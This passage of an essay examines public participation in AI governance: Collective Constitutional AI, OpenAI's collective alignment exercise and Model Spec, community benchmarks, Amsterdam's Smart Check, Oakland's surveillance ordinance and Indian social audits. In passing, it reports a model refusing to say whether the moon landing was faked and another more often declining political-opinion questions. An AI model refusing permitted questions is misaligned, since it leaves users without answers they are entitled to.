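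In 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, a method of training a model on a list of written principles called a constitution. The company's staff wrote the principles. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public involvement in technology, tested whether ordinary Americans could supply them instead. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes each step.

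A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population by age, gender, income and region. The team could not balance the sample by race because the company did not track it. The team also screened out people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. This screening would probably have excluded a claimant whose benefits depended on a model she had never heard of.

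Participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's statements. The researchers wrote 21 statements to start the process, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution. Participants normally had to vote on 30 statements before they could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

Moderators then cut the list to 275 statements. They removed duplicates, nonsense and hateful remarks, but also demands that a new constitution could not meet, such as a statement that the AI should report illegal activity.

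Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups by how they had voted, one of them nearly twice as large as the other. The researchers scored each statement s by multiplying the estimated shares of the two groups, A and B, that agreed with it:

score(s) = P(agree | A, s) × P(agree | B, s).

If 90 per cent of the larger group and 50 per cent of the smaller one agree with a statement, it scores 0.45, even though about three-quarters of all participants support it. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. In effect, a statement needed a score of at least 0.723.

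*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. The score partly answers the objection, since a large group cannot simply outvote a small one. But it protects only the groups that the software finds. If gig drivers made up 14 per cent of each of the two groups, and all of them rejected a statement that everyone else agreed with, it would score 0.86 × 0.86, or 0.74, and still become a principle.

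The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own constitution. The public put more weight than Anthropic on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people, and described behaviour to encourage more often than behaviour to avoid.

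Constitutional AI uses such principles twice. First, the model drafts an answer to a difficult prompt, criticises the draft against a principle and rewrites it, and the developer trains the model on the rewritten answers. Second, the model produces pairs of answers, an AI system picks the one in each pair that better fits a principle, and the developer uses these choices to train the model further. The team trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same.

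| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (per cent correct) | 72.3 | 72.4 |
| School mathematics (per cent correct) | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| Helpfulness (rating points) | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness (rating points) | 0 | 22 |

The ratings in the last two rows come from people who chatted with two models at once and chose the better reply. The gap in helpfulness is well within the margin of error. The 22-point gap in harmlessness is only just statistically significant, and on this scale it means raters would prefer the model with Anthropic's constitution about 53 times in 100.

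The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories that the team tested, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. It also answered some questions that the other model avoided. For example, it explained the evidence that the moon landing was real when asked whether it was faked, while the other model refused to answer. But it more often declined to answer questions about political opinions, and its answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans across the political spectrum. The participants had asked for objectivity, which seems to have made the model less willing to take sides.

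None of these tests directly measured whether the model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) pointed out that nobody had yet investigated this for individual principles. In its experiments, models followed principles about what to avoid better than principles about what to do. If that holds more widely, it is a problem for the public constitution, because over half of its principles encouraged good behaviour. The participants also did not say which principle should take priority when two conflict, so the researchers left that to the model.

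Anthropic's staff chose one idea from the exercise to use in a commercial model, but the company did not turn the public's model into a product. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, Anthropic said in the documentation that it had added a principle on respect for disability rights, drawn from this research.

### OpenAI's collective alignment

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how the company's models should behave. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) mentioned pilot studies of public input with about 1,000 people. That August, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reported on a fuller exercise with about 1,000 participants in 19 countries. Around a third lived in the United States, and others lived in countries such as Mexico, India and Kenya. Participants had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

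Participants each saw between 5 and 20 prompts on which reasonable people might disagree. Without reading the Model Spec, they ranked four possible answers to each prompt and gave their reasons. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Spec. Participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreement was concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

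The 80 per cent figure is less impressive than it looks. If it counts pairs of answers, two people ranking at random would agree on half of them. The model that did the ranking had already learned from human preferences, so it may have favoured answers people like whether or not the Spec called for them. OpenAI acknowledges this influence and says no fully objective reading of the Spec is possible.

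The team looked for rules that would explain the disagreements. In one approach, a model proposed changes to the Spec and tested whether they brought the rankings closer to the participants' own. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes. The researcher could notice things the automated method missed, such as how much participants cared about indirect signs of suicidal intent, but one person cannot read the reasons of a million participants. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the proposals, but the company did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

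According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the results, one of the adopted changes clarified the rule on political content. The old rule allowed "general persuasive political content" that did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new wording keeps that condition and allows political content for a broad audience about any topic, politician or party. A user who wants a speech attacking a particular senator can therefore be more confident of getting one.

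OpenAI did not adopt two proposals that had considerable support. Many participants wanted the model to tailor political content to particular audiences, but the company thought the risk of mass political targeting was too great. A large share also wanted the model to write erotica for consenting adults. OwnYourAI reports that this fitted the company's earlier intentions, but that OpenAI postponed it until more research and product work was done, as LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) also notes.

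OpenAI's rejection of the popular proposal on political targeting is defensible, because someone who ranks four replies to one request has no reason to think about what happens when a campaign makes the same request ten million times. But it also shows that the participants had no binding say, since OpenAI could reject the proposal without anyone else's agreement.

The public's influence also depends on what kind of rule it wants to change. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives each instruction a level of authority. Users and developers cannot override "root" rules, such as the ban on helping to build weapons of mass destruction. "Guidelines" have the least authority, and users can override them implicitly. For example, asking the model to talk like a pirate overrides the guideline against swearing. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt public proposals to change rules with more authority.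 The public therefore has the most influence over defaults that users can already change themselves. These defaults still matter because many people never change them.

### The rules of 2026

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that any employee can propose a change to the Spec and that staff from several departments approve the final text. Dozens of employees have written parts of it. The company says it has made many changes in response to outside views, which it gets from feedback forms, published criticism and organised exercises like the one in 2025.

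On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI promises to keep improving the Spec as it learns from research, use and feedback. The report mentions no survey or vote on the five values. Findings from 2025 may have influenced them, but the public cannot tell how.

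Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in outlook. Mowshowitz disliked the removal of whole sections that told the model to love humanity and be curious, which OpenAI had treated as style guidance. Whether a chatbot should love humanity would have been a good question for the public, because people need no technical training to have a view on it and, unlike erotica or political targeting, it raises few obvious safety problems.

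Mowshowitz also found the document's "red lines" unchanged. One of these in OpenAI's 2025 version was a commitment that humanity should control how AI behaviour is shaped. But humanity has no procedure for exercising this control, and OpenAI's employees still approve the text.

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with its current constitution, which reads more like an essay. In its announcement, the company said it had sought comments from earlier Claude models and from experts in fields such as law, philosophy, theology and psychology, but it did not mention a public vote. The new form would make the 2023 experiment hard to repeat, because Polis needs short statements that people can accept or reject one at a time. Participants could still vote on particular cases or read and discuss a draft, though either would take longer.

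### Tests that communities write

People outside a company can write tests for its models without being invited. Masakhane, a network of African language researchers, started with the problem that most African languages had very little data for judging machine translation. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto et al., 2020) describes how Masakhane's members, many of them without formal training, built datasets and benchmarks for more than 30 languages. People evaluated the translations for about a third of these languages. The members chose the problem and did the work themselves, without a developer's product team setting the questions.

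*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes Samiksha, a test of how AI systems answer health questions in India. Researchers from Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project worked on it with civil-society organisations, and community members influenced what to test, how to build the test and how to score the answers. Their input matters because a medically correct reply can be useless to someone who cannot afford the food it recommends. Samiksha is less independent than Masakhane's work because a large AI company helped run it.

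A developer can ignore a bad score on either kind of test. The score is more useful to a buyer. If a state health department refused to buy any chatbot that failed Samiksha, the people who wrote the test would influence a deployment decision, and developers would have a reason to improve their models.

Controlling data can give a community more power than a test can. In 2018, Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, asked speakers of Māori to record themselves, and about 2,500 people contributed some 310 hours of speech in ten days. Te Hiku used the recordings to build its own speech-recognition system and has refused to give them to large technology companies. Its licence requires any use of the data to benefit Māori. Te Hiku has a binding say over these recordings, but not over models that companies train on Māori speech they find elsewhere.

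### Forums where people discuss the questions first

In a deliberative forum, people read background material, question experts and talk to one another before giving their views, whereas most survey participants answer alone and quickly. Meta held a forum on chatbots in October 2023 with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Most participants thought it was acceptable for a chatbot to use past conversations to improve its answers and to behave like a human, as long as it told people what it was doing.

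In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to run similar experiments. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, one of these teams (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) asked Americans how an AI assistant should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. Participants discussed the issues online, and GPT-4 drafted guidelines from the points that people on different sides accepted. Experts and members of the public revised the drafts before a final vote. Support for the resulting guidelines ranged from 75 to 81 per cent overall, and was at least 70 per cent in every age, religious, racial and political group the team looked at.

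OpenAI reported in January 2024 that many of the ten teams found their participants more hopeful, after the discussions, about the public's ability to help guide AI. This is encouraging, but it measures how people felt about the process, and they might feel differently a year later if the company had not used their guidelines.

### How often participants decide anything

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, by Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023), is the review of 80 projects that the OECD essay cites. They sorted participation into four modes: consulting people, including them, collaborating with them, and letting them own the project. Most projects were at the consulting end. They also examined why project teams wanted participants, whom they chose and what was open to discussion, and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners, partly to understand the practical limits on giving participants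 a larger role.

In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (2024), Suresh, Tseng and colleagues argue that affected communities cannot meaningfully shape a general-purpose model, because nobody can foresee all the ways people will use it. A market trader, for example, can say much more about what a lender should count as proof of income than about how a chatbot should behave in general.

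Suresh and colleagues therefore propose more public participation at the stages closer to a model's use. People in one field, such as finance or health care, would develop shared rules and tools for adapting general models, and the communities affected by a particular product would help shape it. Traders could then influence the rules for every lender that used the shared tools, without approaching each one. But someone would have to make lenders use the tools, so the proposal works best where a regulator or a group of large buyers can require this.

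Suresh and colleagues seem right about general models. Collective Constitutional AI and OpenAI's exercise both asked how a general chatbot should behave, and people mostly gave answers that few would oppose, such as honesty and objectivity. People disagree much more sharply over a pay formula or a fraud score, because one side's gain is often the other's loss.

### What consultation does well

Consultation avoids Olson's free-rider problem because the company finds the participants and usually pays them for their time. It is also fast. Konya and colleagues could run their process in two weeks with more than 1,500 people for around $10,000, or less than $7 per person. The App Drivers Union in Massachusetts, by contrast, needed 16 months just to win certification. A developer that updates its rules several times a year could afford to consult the public each time.

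A good sample can also be more representative than the people who turn up to meetings. Activists and union officers usually have more time and stronger opinions than the people they speak for. In a random sample, a courier who has never attended a meeting has the same chance of being selected as one who attends them all.

This advantage is much weaker for a small group. If one person in a thousand has lost benefits because of a fraud score, a sample of 1,000 people will contain one of them on average, and more than a third of such samples will contain none. A developer could solve this by recruiting affected people separately. It could add 200 of these claimants to its national sample and report their answers on their own, so that the other 1,000 people's answers do not outweigh theirs. The developer would need help from benefits agencies or claimants' organisations to find them.

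### What the company still controls

Whoever chooses the question can leave out the most important matters. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages. Two years earlier, Meta's forum had discussed whether chatbots could behave like humans, but discussing that general question did not replace showing people the rules that staff were using.

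A company can rightly argue that no single exercise can cover everything, and that narrow questions get more useful answers. This defence would be stronger if participants could add their own questions, or if an outside organisation set part of the agenda. The moderators of Collective Constitutional AI had a fair technical reason for removing the statement about reporting illegal activity, because new principles alone could not give the model that ability. They could still have passed the statement on to the people at Anthropic who decide what tools the model gets.

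The company also picks the sample. Requiring participants to read English or know something about AI makes an exercise cheaper and the data cleaner, but it excludes many people the systems affect. Translation and a short introduction to the subject would solve much of this problem. Huang and colleagues recommend more teaching, more time and adapted language for communities with little experience of AI.

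The hardest objection to answer is that the company decides what to do with the results. OpenAI would reply that it is responsible if the model causes harm, and that participants judged individual model responses without weighing the wider risks. This justifies some power to reject proposals, but it does not explain why the company alone should judge its rejections. OpenAI did publish its reasons for rejecting the two proposals, so critics can dispute them.

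A developer could go further by announcing the rules of the exercise before recruiting participants. It might promise to adopt any change to its defaults that won 75 per cent support, both in the whole sample and among the people most affected, unless an independent reviewer found a specific safety risk. If the company could neither dismiss the reviewer nor withdraw the promise once it had seen the results, participants would have a binding say over those defaults.

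## Consultation, refusal and public audit of government systems

Public agencies also consult people about the automated systems used to score, watch and pay them. But a mother whose county scores her family for the risk of child abuse did not choose the system, and neither she nor a benefit claimant can turn to another agency.

Such people have more reason than most to want a power of refusal, meaning the power to stop a deployment before it starts or once it is running. Suppose an agency plans to score benefit claims for fraud. Claimants might ask it to leave postcodes out of the score, which is advice on improving the system, or they might object to the deployment itself and tell the agency not to score anybody. That objection is a refusal only if the agency then has to stop, and is otherwise still advice.

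A survey of the general public is a poor guide to what welfare recipients would refuse. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes research which found that people who do not receive benefits overestimate how much recipients trust AI in welfare decisions, even when they are rewarded for judging recipients' views realistically. A hypothetical right of appeal raised trust only slightly, so recipients seem to object to more than the risk of an uncorrected mistake.

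### Allegheny and Detroit

Agencies often consult people and then deploy a system much as they had planned. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, blame the way agencies document participation. An agency decides in advance what it will record, such as the number of meetings or a summary of comments. These categories have room for a request for better data security but not for a demand to scrap the system, so the demand goes unrecorded. Pandey and Saxena call this the legibility trap, after the political scientist James Scott's account of how states simplify societies to administer them.

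The two researchers studied 22 documents dated between 2014 and 2024. Eight concern a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, seven concern police cameras in Detroit, and seven concern Oakland's rules on surveillance. Most are official papers such as contracts, policies and evaluations, and a few come from community groups and the press. Both researchers coded every document for how the community's voice appears, what words describe its input, how officials justify their decisions, where in the document the community appears, and what is missing. They settled disagreements by discussion.

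Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used its Family Screening Tool since August 2016. When someone calls the child-welfare hotline about a family, the tool produces a risk score that helps staff decide whether to investigate. A county information sheet says that community engagement was a priority and reports six meetings. A separate evaluation shows that the outsiders consulted were service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. Pandey and Saxena found no sign in any of the documents that affected families took part.

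In other research, families had objected to treating poverty as a sign that a child is in danger. The county's documents discuss accuracy and racial disparities but not this objection. An ethics review that the county commissioned concluded that not using the most accurate tool available would raise significant ethical problems. Accuracy matters because a child can die if a case is missed, but a tool can be accurate on average and still subject poor families to investigations that richer families with the same problems avoid.

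Detroit's Project Green Light connects cameras at shops, petrol stations and other businesses to the police. In 2017 the police bought facial recognition software for it without public input or a council vote. When the contract came before the council in September 2020, Tawana Petty, a local organiser, said that Detroit was using racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. The council extended the contract. James Tate, a councillor who voted for the extension, said that victims of crime wanted every available tool.

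Pandey and Saxena argue that the council treated a charge of racial injustice as one preference to weigh against another. Tate could fairly answer that victims are affected too, and that many are Black. But weighing the two sides would have required him to respond to Petty's point about race, and in his reported explanation he did not. After years of campaigning, Petty said she was "beyond exhausted". Pandey and Saxena consider it a harm in itself to keep asking people for testimony and never give them a substantive reply.

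Detroit passed a law in 2021 that requires a public hearing and a council vote before the police acquire new surveillance technology. The law has an exception for urgent circumstances. Petty objected that the police would decide what counted as urgent and the council would approve it behind closed doors.

### How Oakland's ordinance works

In January 2016, after residents organised against a surveillance centre at the city's port, Oakland, California, created a Privacy Advisory Commission of nine volunteers. The city adopted a surveillance law in 2018, and the Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) strengthened it.

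If the police want a new kind of camera, they must tell the commission before they seek money for it. They must then submit a report on the camera's purpose, cost, alternatives and effects on civil rights, along with a policy on who may use it and how. The commission has 90 days to recommend that the City Council adopt, change or reject the policy. The Council must consider this advice at a public meeting. It may approve the camera only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the proposal protects civil liberties, and that no cheaper or less intrusive option would work as well.

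Each year the police must report on how they used the camera, and the Council must reconsider its judgement. If the Council changes its mind, the police must stop using the camera. Anyone can go to court to enforce the law, and a person whom the city watched unlawfully can claim at least $1,000 or $100 for each day of the violation, whichever is greater.

The ordinance also bans some technologies outright, however useful the police think they would be. The city banned facial recognition first, and in 2021 extended the ban to other ways of identifying people at a distance, such as by voice or gait, and to software that predicts where crime will happen or who will commit it. City staff may not request or use the results of such systems either, so the police cannot ask a neighbouring force to identify a face for them.

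City staff can use technology without the Council's approval in an emergency, when the police believe in good faith that someone faces death or serious injury, or that evidence of such harm is about to be destroyed. They can also do so at events of at least 10,000 people that might turn dangerous. They must stop when the emergency or event ends, report to the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission afterwards, and normally return any borrowed equipment within seven days. In September 2020, the commission had police reports on using technology under these rules to review.

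As in Detroit, the police decide for themselves whether a situation is urgent, and the commission learns of it only after the emergency ends. The exception suspends the approval process, but the bans apply "notwithstanding any other provision" of the law, so on a plain reading the police may not use facial recognition even in an emergency.

### The limits of the commission's power

The commission has no veto. In October 2025 it voted 4–2 against a police plan for 290 cameras that read number plates, from the company Flock Safety. Piedmont Exedra reports that the Council heard from 145 members of the public in December and then approved the two-year, $2.25 million contract 7–1. Opponents feared that federal agencies would use the data to find immigrants. One supporter, a Vietnamese immigrant, said the cameras protected immigrants' businesses from robbery.

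The Council added five independent audits and rules against sharing data outside the state. The objections may have improved the contract, but they did not stop it. By August 2026 the city had still not signed it, according to Oakland Review of Books' *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (2026). This delay is not a refusal, because the Council had already approved the contract.

The commissioners do not seem to oppose all surveillance. In April 2026 they considered a police report on a tool already in use, and the motion before them found that its benefits outweighed its costs, according to draft minutes of the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission (2026). Lack of staff is a bigger problem for the commission than any hostility to surveillance. Its nine seats are for volunteers, who cannot easily chase a police department for records, and two were empty in September 2025, according to the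 commission's *Regular Meeting Agenda* (2025). In 2021 a group called Secure Justice sued the city, alleging that the police and the city's lawyers had withheld documents the commission had asked for.

Pandey and Saxena describe Oakland as a partial escape from the trap. They credit four features: the law allowed a binding refusal before any particular proposal arose, the reviewing body is outside the police, the police must justify their technology, and the review happens every year. These features help, but the power to refuse belongs to the Council. Its members answer to all of the city's voters, and a small group that the cameras put at risk has only its share of those votes.

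### What the documents can prove

Documents cannot show why officials left something out. Allegheny's staff may have avoided parents who would object, found none willing to come, or written a short information sheet that omitted most of what happened. Pandey and Saxena reply that the trap does not depend on anyone's bad faith. That is reasonable, but they also claim that the categories caused the omissions. Testing this would require recordings of the meetings or interviews with the reports' writers.

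The documents are also uneven. The study was supposed to include one community document for each case, as a baseline for identifying what officials had left out, but it lists none for Allegheny. The evidence on the Detroit vote comes from a local radio station's report rather than the council's minutes, so it partly reflects what a journalist chose to include.

Oakland's 2021 ordinance is evidence against the strongest version of the claim, that official records systematically leave out the input that would most constrain an agency. It states that predictive policing draws on arrest data that can encode racist policing, and that several studies have shown such tools to "perpetuate systemic racism". Petty told Detroit's council something close to this, and in Oakland it became the stated reason for a ban. An official document can therefore record a fundamental objection when its writers intend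 to act on that objection.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam is a useful test because the city recorded an objection that it did not welcome. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, a model to flag welfare applications for investigation. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people and find more real problems. More than half of the city's investigations of applicants found nothing wrong, and an investigation can mean handing over bank statements or receiving an unannounced home visit.

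In autumn 2021 the team presented its plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others. "We distrusted it from the start," Anke van der Vliet, one of its longest-serving members, said in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). After two more meetings, the council advised the city in March 2022 to end the experiment. It argued that using characteristics such as age to predict fraud was discriminatory, and that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. It also complained that the city's algorithms lacked democratic control.

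The city removed age and some other variables, leaving 15, and carried on. On the research site openresearch.amsterdam, it reports the Participation Council's demand to stop, then says the team used the feedback to remove potentially discriminatory variables from the model. Amsterdam thus treated a refusal as advice on design, much as Pandey and Saxena would predict. Although officials recorded the demand accurately, they could ignore it because the council had no vote.

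### Choosing what counts as fair

The first test of the model, in May 2022, gave the recipients good reason to worry. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the city's figures. Out of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, the model flagged 346, including 137 who did not need investigating. Out of every 1,000 applicants without Dutch nationality, it flagged 530, including 177 who did not need investigating.

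Whether this is unfair, and to whom, depends on the measure. Applicants without Dutch nationality were about 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged (177 against 137). But among those flagged, Dutch applicants were more often innocent (40 per cent against 33 per cent). The city chose to equalise the first measure so that each group would face needless investigations at the same rate. The choice was defensible, but it was also a value judgement, and benefit recipients know as much about such judgements as data scientists do.

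To correct the bias, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applicants whose files had contained real problems, it gave less weight to those with non-Western nationalities and more to those with Western ones. It did the reverse for applicants whose files had contained none. This almost closed the gap on the chosen measure, but it widened the gap on the second measure and the gap between parents and people without children.

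Amsterdam then tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. Bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others, and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model led to more investigations than before but was hardly any better at finding real problems. The city, by contrast, said that the model appeared to outperform the old method and produced fewer false alarms, though it called the analysis of bias inconclusive.

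In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot because he could not be sure the model did not discriminate. The city council, which had learned of the project only when the pilot was about to begin, agreed in April 2024. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

The recipients got the result they had asked for, 20 months late. Their advice may have helped, since the officials and councillors who ended the project shared many of their concerns. Hans de Zwart, an outside adviser who had also told the city to stop, shared many of them too. But if the pilot had shown no bias, the city could have gone on using Smart Check over the recipients' objections. The city closed the Participation Council in 2024, so it would not even have to consult that body about a successor to the model.

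After stopping the model, Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, who had also been wrongly flagging women and Dutch applicants more often than others. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". Van der Vliet replied that recipients had always said the old process was discriminatory. A group that can only refuse new systems cannot change the practices those systems were meant to replace.

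### Reading the records aloud

In the 1990s, poor labourers in Rajasthan, in north-western India, found a way to challenge how they were treated on government projects. They worked on roads, small dams and similar projects, often for less than the minimum wage. When they complained, officials said the records showed they had not done enough work, but would not let them see the records.

The Mazdoor Kisan Shakti Sangathan (roughly, the Organisation for the Power of Workers and Peasants) obtained some of these papers. One of its founders, Nikhil Dey, later worked on Rajasthan's gig-work law. The group held its first public hearing in December 1994, in the village of Kot Kirana. Organisers read out the names, dates and payments from the attendance rolls, and villagers said whether they were correct. Some of the people listed as workers had died or moved away.

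A social audit is a public check of official records against the testimony of the people they describe. It needs little technical skill. If an official roll lists a woman as having worked 12 days at 200 rupees a day, but she says she worked and was paid for only seven, then 1,000 rupees are unaccounted for. Neighbours who were on the same site can say whether she is right.

Officials could end the hearings by refusing to release their files, so the group campaigned for a legal right to see them. It held a 40-day sit-in in Beawar in 1996. Rajasthan passed a right-to-information law in 2000, and India passed one in 2005. Another national law that year guaranteed rural households up to 100 days of paid work a year and required village assemblies to carry out regular social audits of the projects. Rules issued in 2011 called for an audit every six months, organised by a unit independent of the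 officials who run the scheme.

The southern state of Andhra Pradesh took this furthest. It trained young people from labourers' families to go from house to house with the records and inspect the worksites. They then presented their findings at a hearing that the responsible officials had to attend.

### Whether social audits reduce fraud

The economists Farzana Afridi and Vegard Iversen studied reports from up to three rounds of audits in 300 village councils in Andhra Pradesh between 2006 and 2010. Auditors found plenty of fraud, but the total number of irregularities did not fall significantly from one round to the next. Theft from wages, which workers can spot easily because they know how many days they worked, became somewhat less of a problem, while irregularities in buying materials, which are harder for workers to check, increased.

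Officials also faced few consequences. About 87 per cent of the missing money had not been recovered, and fewer than 1 per cent of the cases in which auditors identified someone responsible ended in dismissal or prosecution. Auditors may have got better at finding fraud, which would hide some improvement. Even so, the study suggests that exposure alone deters fraud only weakly.

The audits also depend on funding from the government they scrutinise. The central government gives the audit units up to 0.5 per cent of what the scheme spends, and the units have often had to wait for it. *The Hindu* reported in November 2023 that only six states had audited more than half of their village councils that year.

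### Protests against the attendance app

India's rural development ministry tried to use software to stop false attendance records. Its app, the National Mobile Monitoring System, became compulsory on larger worksites in May 2022 and on almost all worksites in January 2023. Each day, a supervisor must upload two photographs of the workers that are stamped with the time and place.

The app was meant to solve the same problem as the hearings in Rajasthan, but it moved the risk onto the workers. If the phone had no signal or the upload failed, a labourer could lose a day's pay for work she had done. People paid by the task who finished early had to wait for the second photograph. In February 2023, workers from several states began a planned 100-day protest in Delhi. They demanded that the government withdraw the app and drop a plan to route all wages through Aadhaar, the national biometric identity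 system.

The ministry kept the app but allowed supervisors to take photographs offline and upload them later, and let district officials enter attendance by hand in exceptional cases. These changes dealt with some of the lost wages, but the workers had asked the ministry to scrap the app and had no power to make it do so.

In July 2025 the ministry acknowledged that supervisors were misusing the app by uploading irrelevant pictures, photographing old photographs and using one picture for several attendance rolls. It ordered village officials to check every picture by hand, which added work but did not involve asking the labourers whether the records were true. That December, Parliament passed a law to replace the rural employment guarantee. The new law keeps social audits twice a year, but also provides for monitoring by mobile phone and AI to detect fraud.

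Rural workers do not object to all such technology. The economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar ran a large randomised trial of biometric payment cards in Andhra Pradesh. Workers in areas with the cards got their wages faster and lost less to theft, and the great majority preferred the cards to the old system. Unlike the app, which gave workers a new way to lose money, the cards made it harder for officials to take it. An agency might have learned this at little expense by asking workers to compare the two before it deployed the app.

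### A social audit of an automated system

*Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) argues that transparency is worth little unless the people affected can understand what an agency discloses and act on it. Amsterdam went further than most cities by publishing an entry on Smart Check in the Dutch Algorithm Register. According to the entry, the model used 15 data points, but a general description cannot show an applicant which facts about her raised her score, or whether those facts were correct.

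Auditors would therefore need a plain-language record for each person showing the data the system used, the result and what officials did next. Smart Check, for example, counted the addresses an applicant had on file. The applicant can say whether the city had the right number, just as a labourer can say how many days she worked. Auditors would also have to visit people the system did not flag or pay, because a worker left off an attendance record does not appear in the files.

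Testimony cannot settle every question about a system. Smart Check flagged applicants who scored above 0.56, and no applicant can tell from her own case whether 0.60 would have been a better threshold. Answering that takes statistics on thousands of cases and an engineer who works for the auditors rather than the agency. Hidden errors in a model, like the contractor's missing cement, would probably escape an audit that relied on testimony alone.

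Privacy is a harder problem here than it was in Kot Kirana. Reading out who worked on a dam embarrasses only the people who cheated, but a public hearing should not identify families the county suspects of hurting their children. Auditors could interview people privately, with their consent, and present only totals at the hearing. Statistical tests could follow the example of those on Smart Check, which Lighthouse Reports designed and the city ran on its confidential files, giving the journalists only the totals. The journalists had to trust the city to run the tests honestly, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. A law could avoid this reliance on the city by giving independent auditors secure access to the files.

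The audit would also need consequences, as the unrecovered money in Andhra Pradesh shows. A city could set a limit in advance, such as that no more than four in ten of the people its model flags turn out to have done nothing wrong. If auditors checked 200 flagged cases and found that 110 of the people had done nothing wrong, the city would have to suspend the model until a new audit showed that it had fixed the problem. Benefit recipients would help set the limit, and their testimony would count in deciding whether the city had broken it. They would therefore have part of the power of refusal that Amsterdam's Participation Council lacked.

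## Strikes, withdrawal of data and lawsuits

Amsterdam's benefit recipients could only advise the city to drop Smart Check. People without a formal say in a decision can sometimes apply pressure by withholding something an organisation needs. Riders can refuse to work, users can withhold or alter their data, and people with a legal claim can refuse to drop it until the other side offers them something. How well this works depends partly on how many people have to join in. Even a company that gives way may leave the system unchanged.

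### The Indian delivery strikes

The Indian Federation of App-Based Transport and two state unions, from Telangana and Karnataka, called nationwide strikes for 25 and 31 December 2025. According to Deccan Herald, they wanted companies to stop blocking accounts arbitrarily, scrap ultra-fast delivery and provide social security. Before the second strike, Outlook Business' *No More 10-Minute Orders?* put the number of strikers at 170,000. Even if all 170,000 took part, they were a small share of the workforce, since Telangana alone has nearly 600,000 gig workers.

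Many riders didn't log in on New Year's Eve. One Blinkit rider said they would stay at home in their blankets, according to Outlook India's *Zomato Said ‘Failed Protest’ But Gig Workers’ Protest Succeeds*. Zomato offered riders up to 3,000 rupees for the day and waived its penalties for refusing orders, while Swiggy offered up to 10,000 rupees over two days. Zomato's owner, Eternal, called this normal for the season, but a union accused companies of trying to sabotage the strike. The bonuses made striking more costly, and The Hitavada's *E-com, food delivery services largely unaffected by gig workers’ strike* reports that most customers noticed little.

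Two weeks later the companies gave up their slogan. The News Minute's *Blinkit drops 10-minute delivery claim, other platforms to follow suit?* reports that the labour minister, Mansukh Mandaviya, chaired meetings where they agreed to remove delivery-time promises from advertisements and social media. Blinkit was the first to do so, and Telangana Today's *After Blinkit, Zepto and Swiggy Instamart scrap 10-minute delivery taglines* adds Flipkart Minutes to the list. So the companies acted under government pressure, and they gave their assurances to the minister, which riders cannot enforce.

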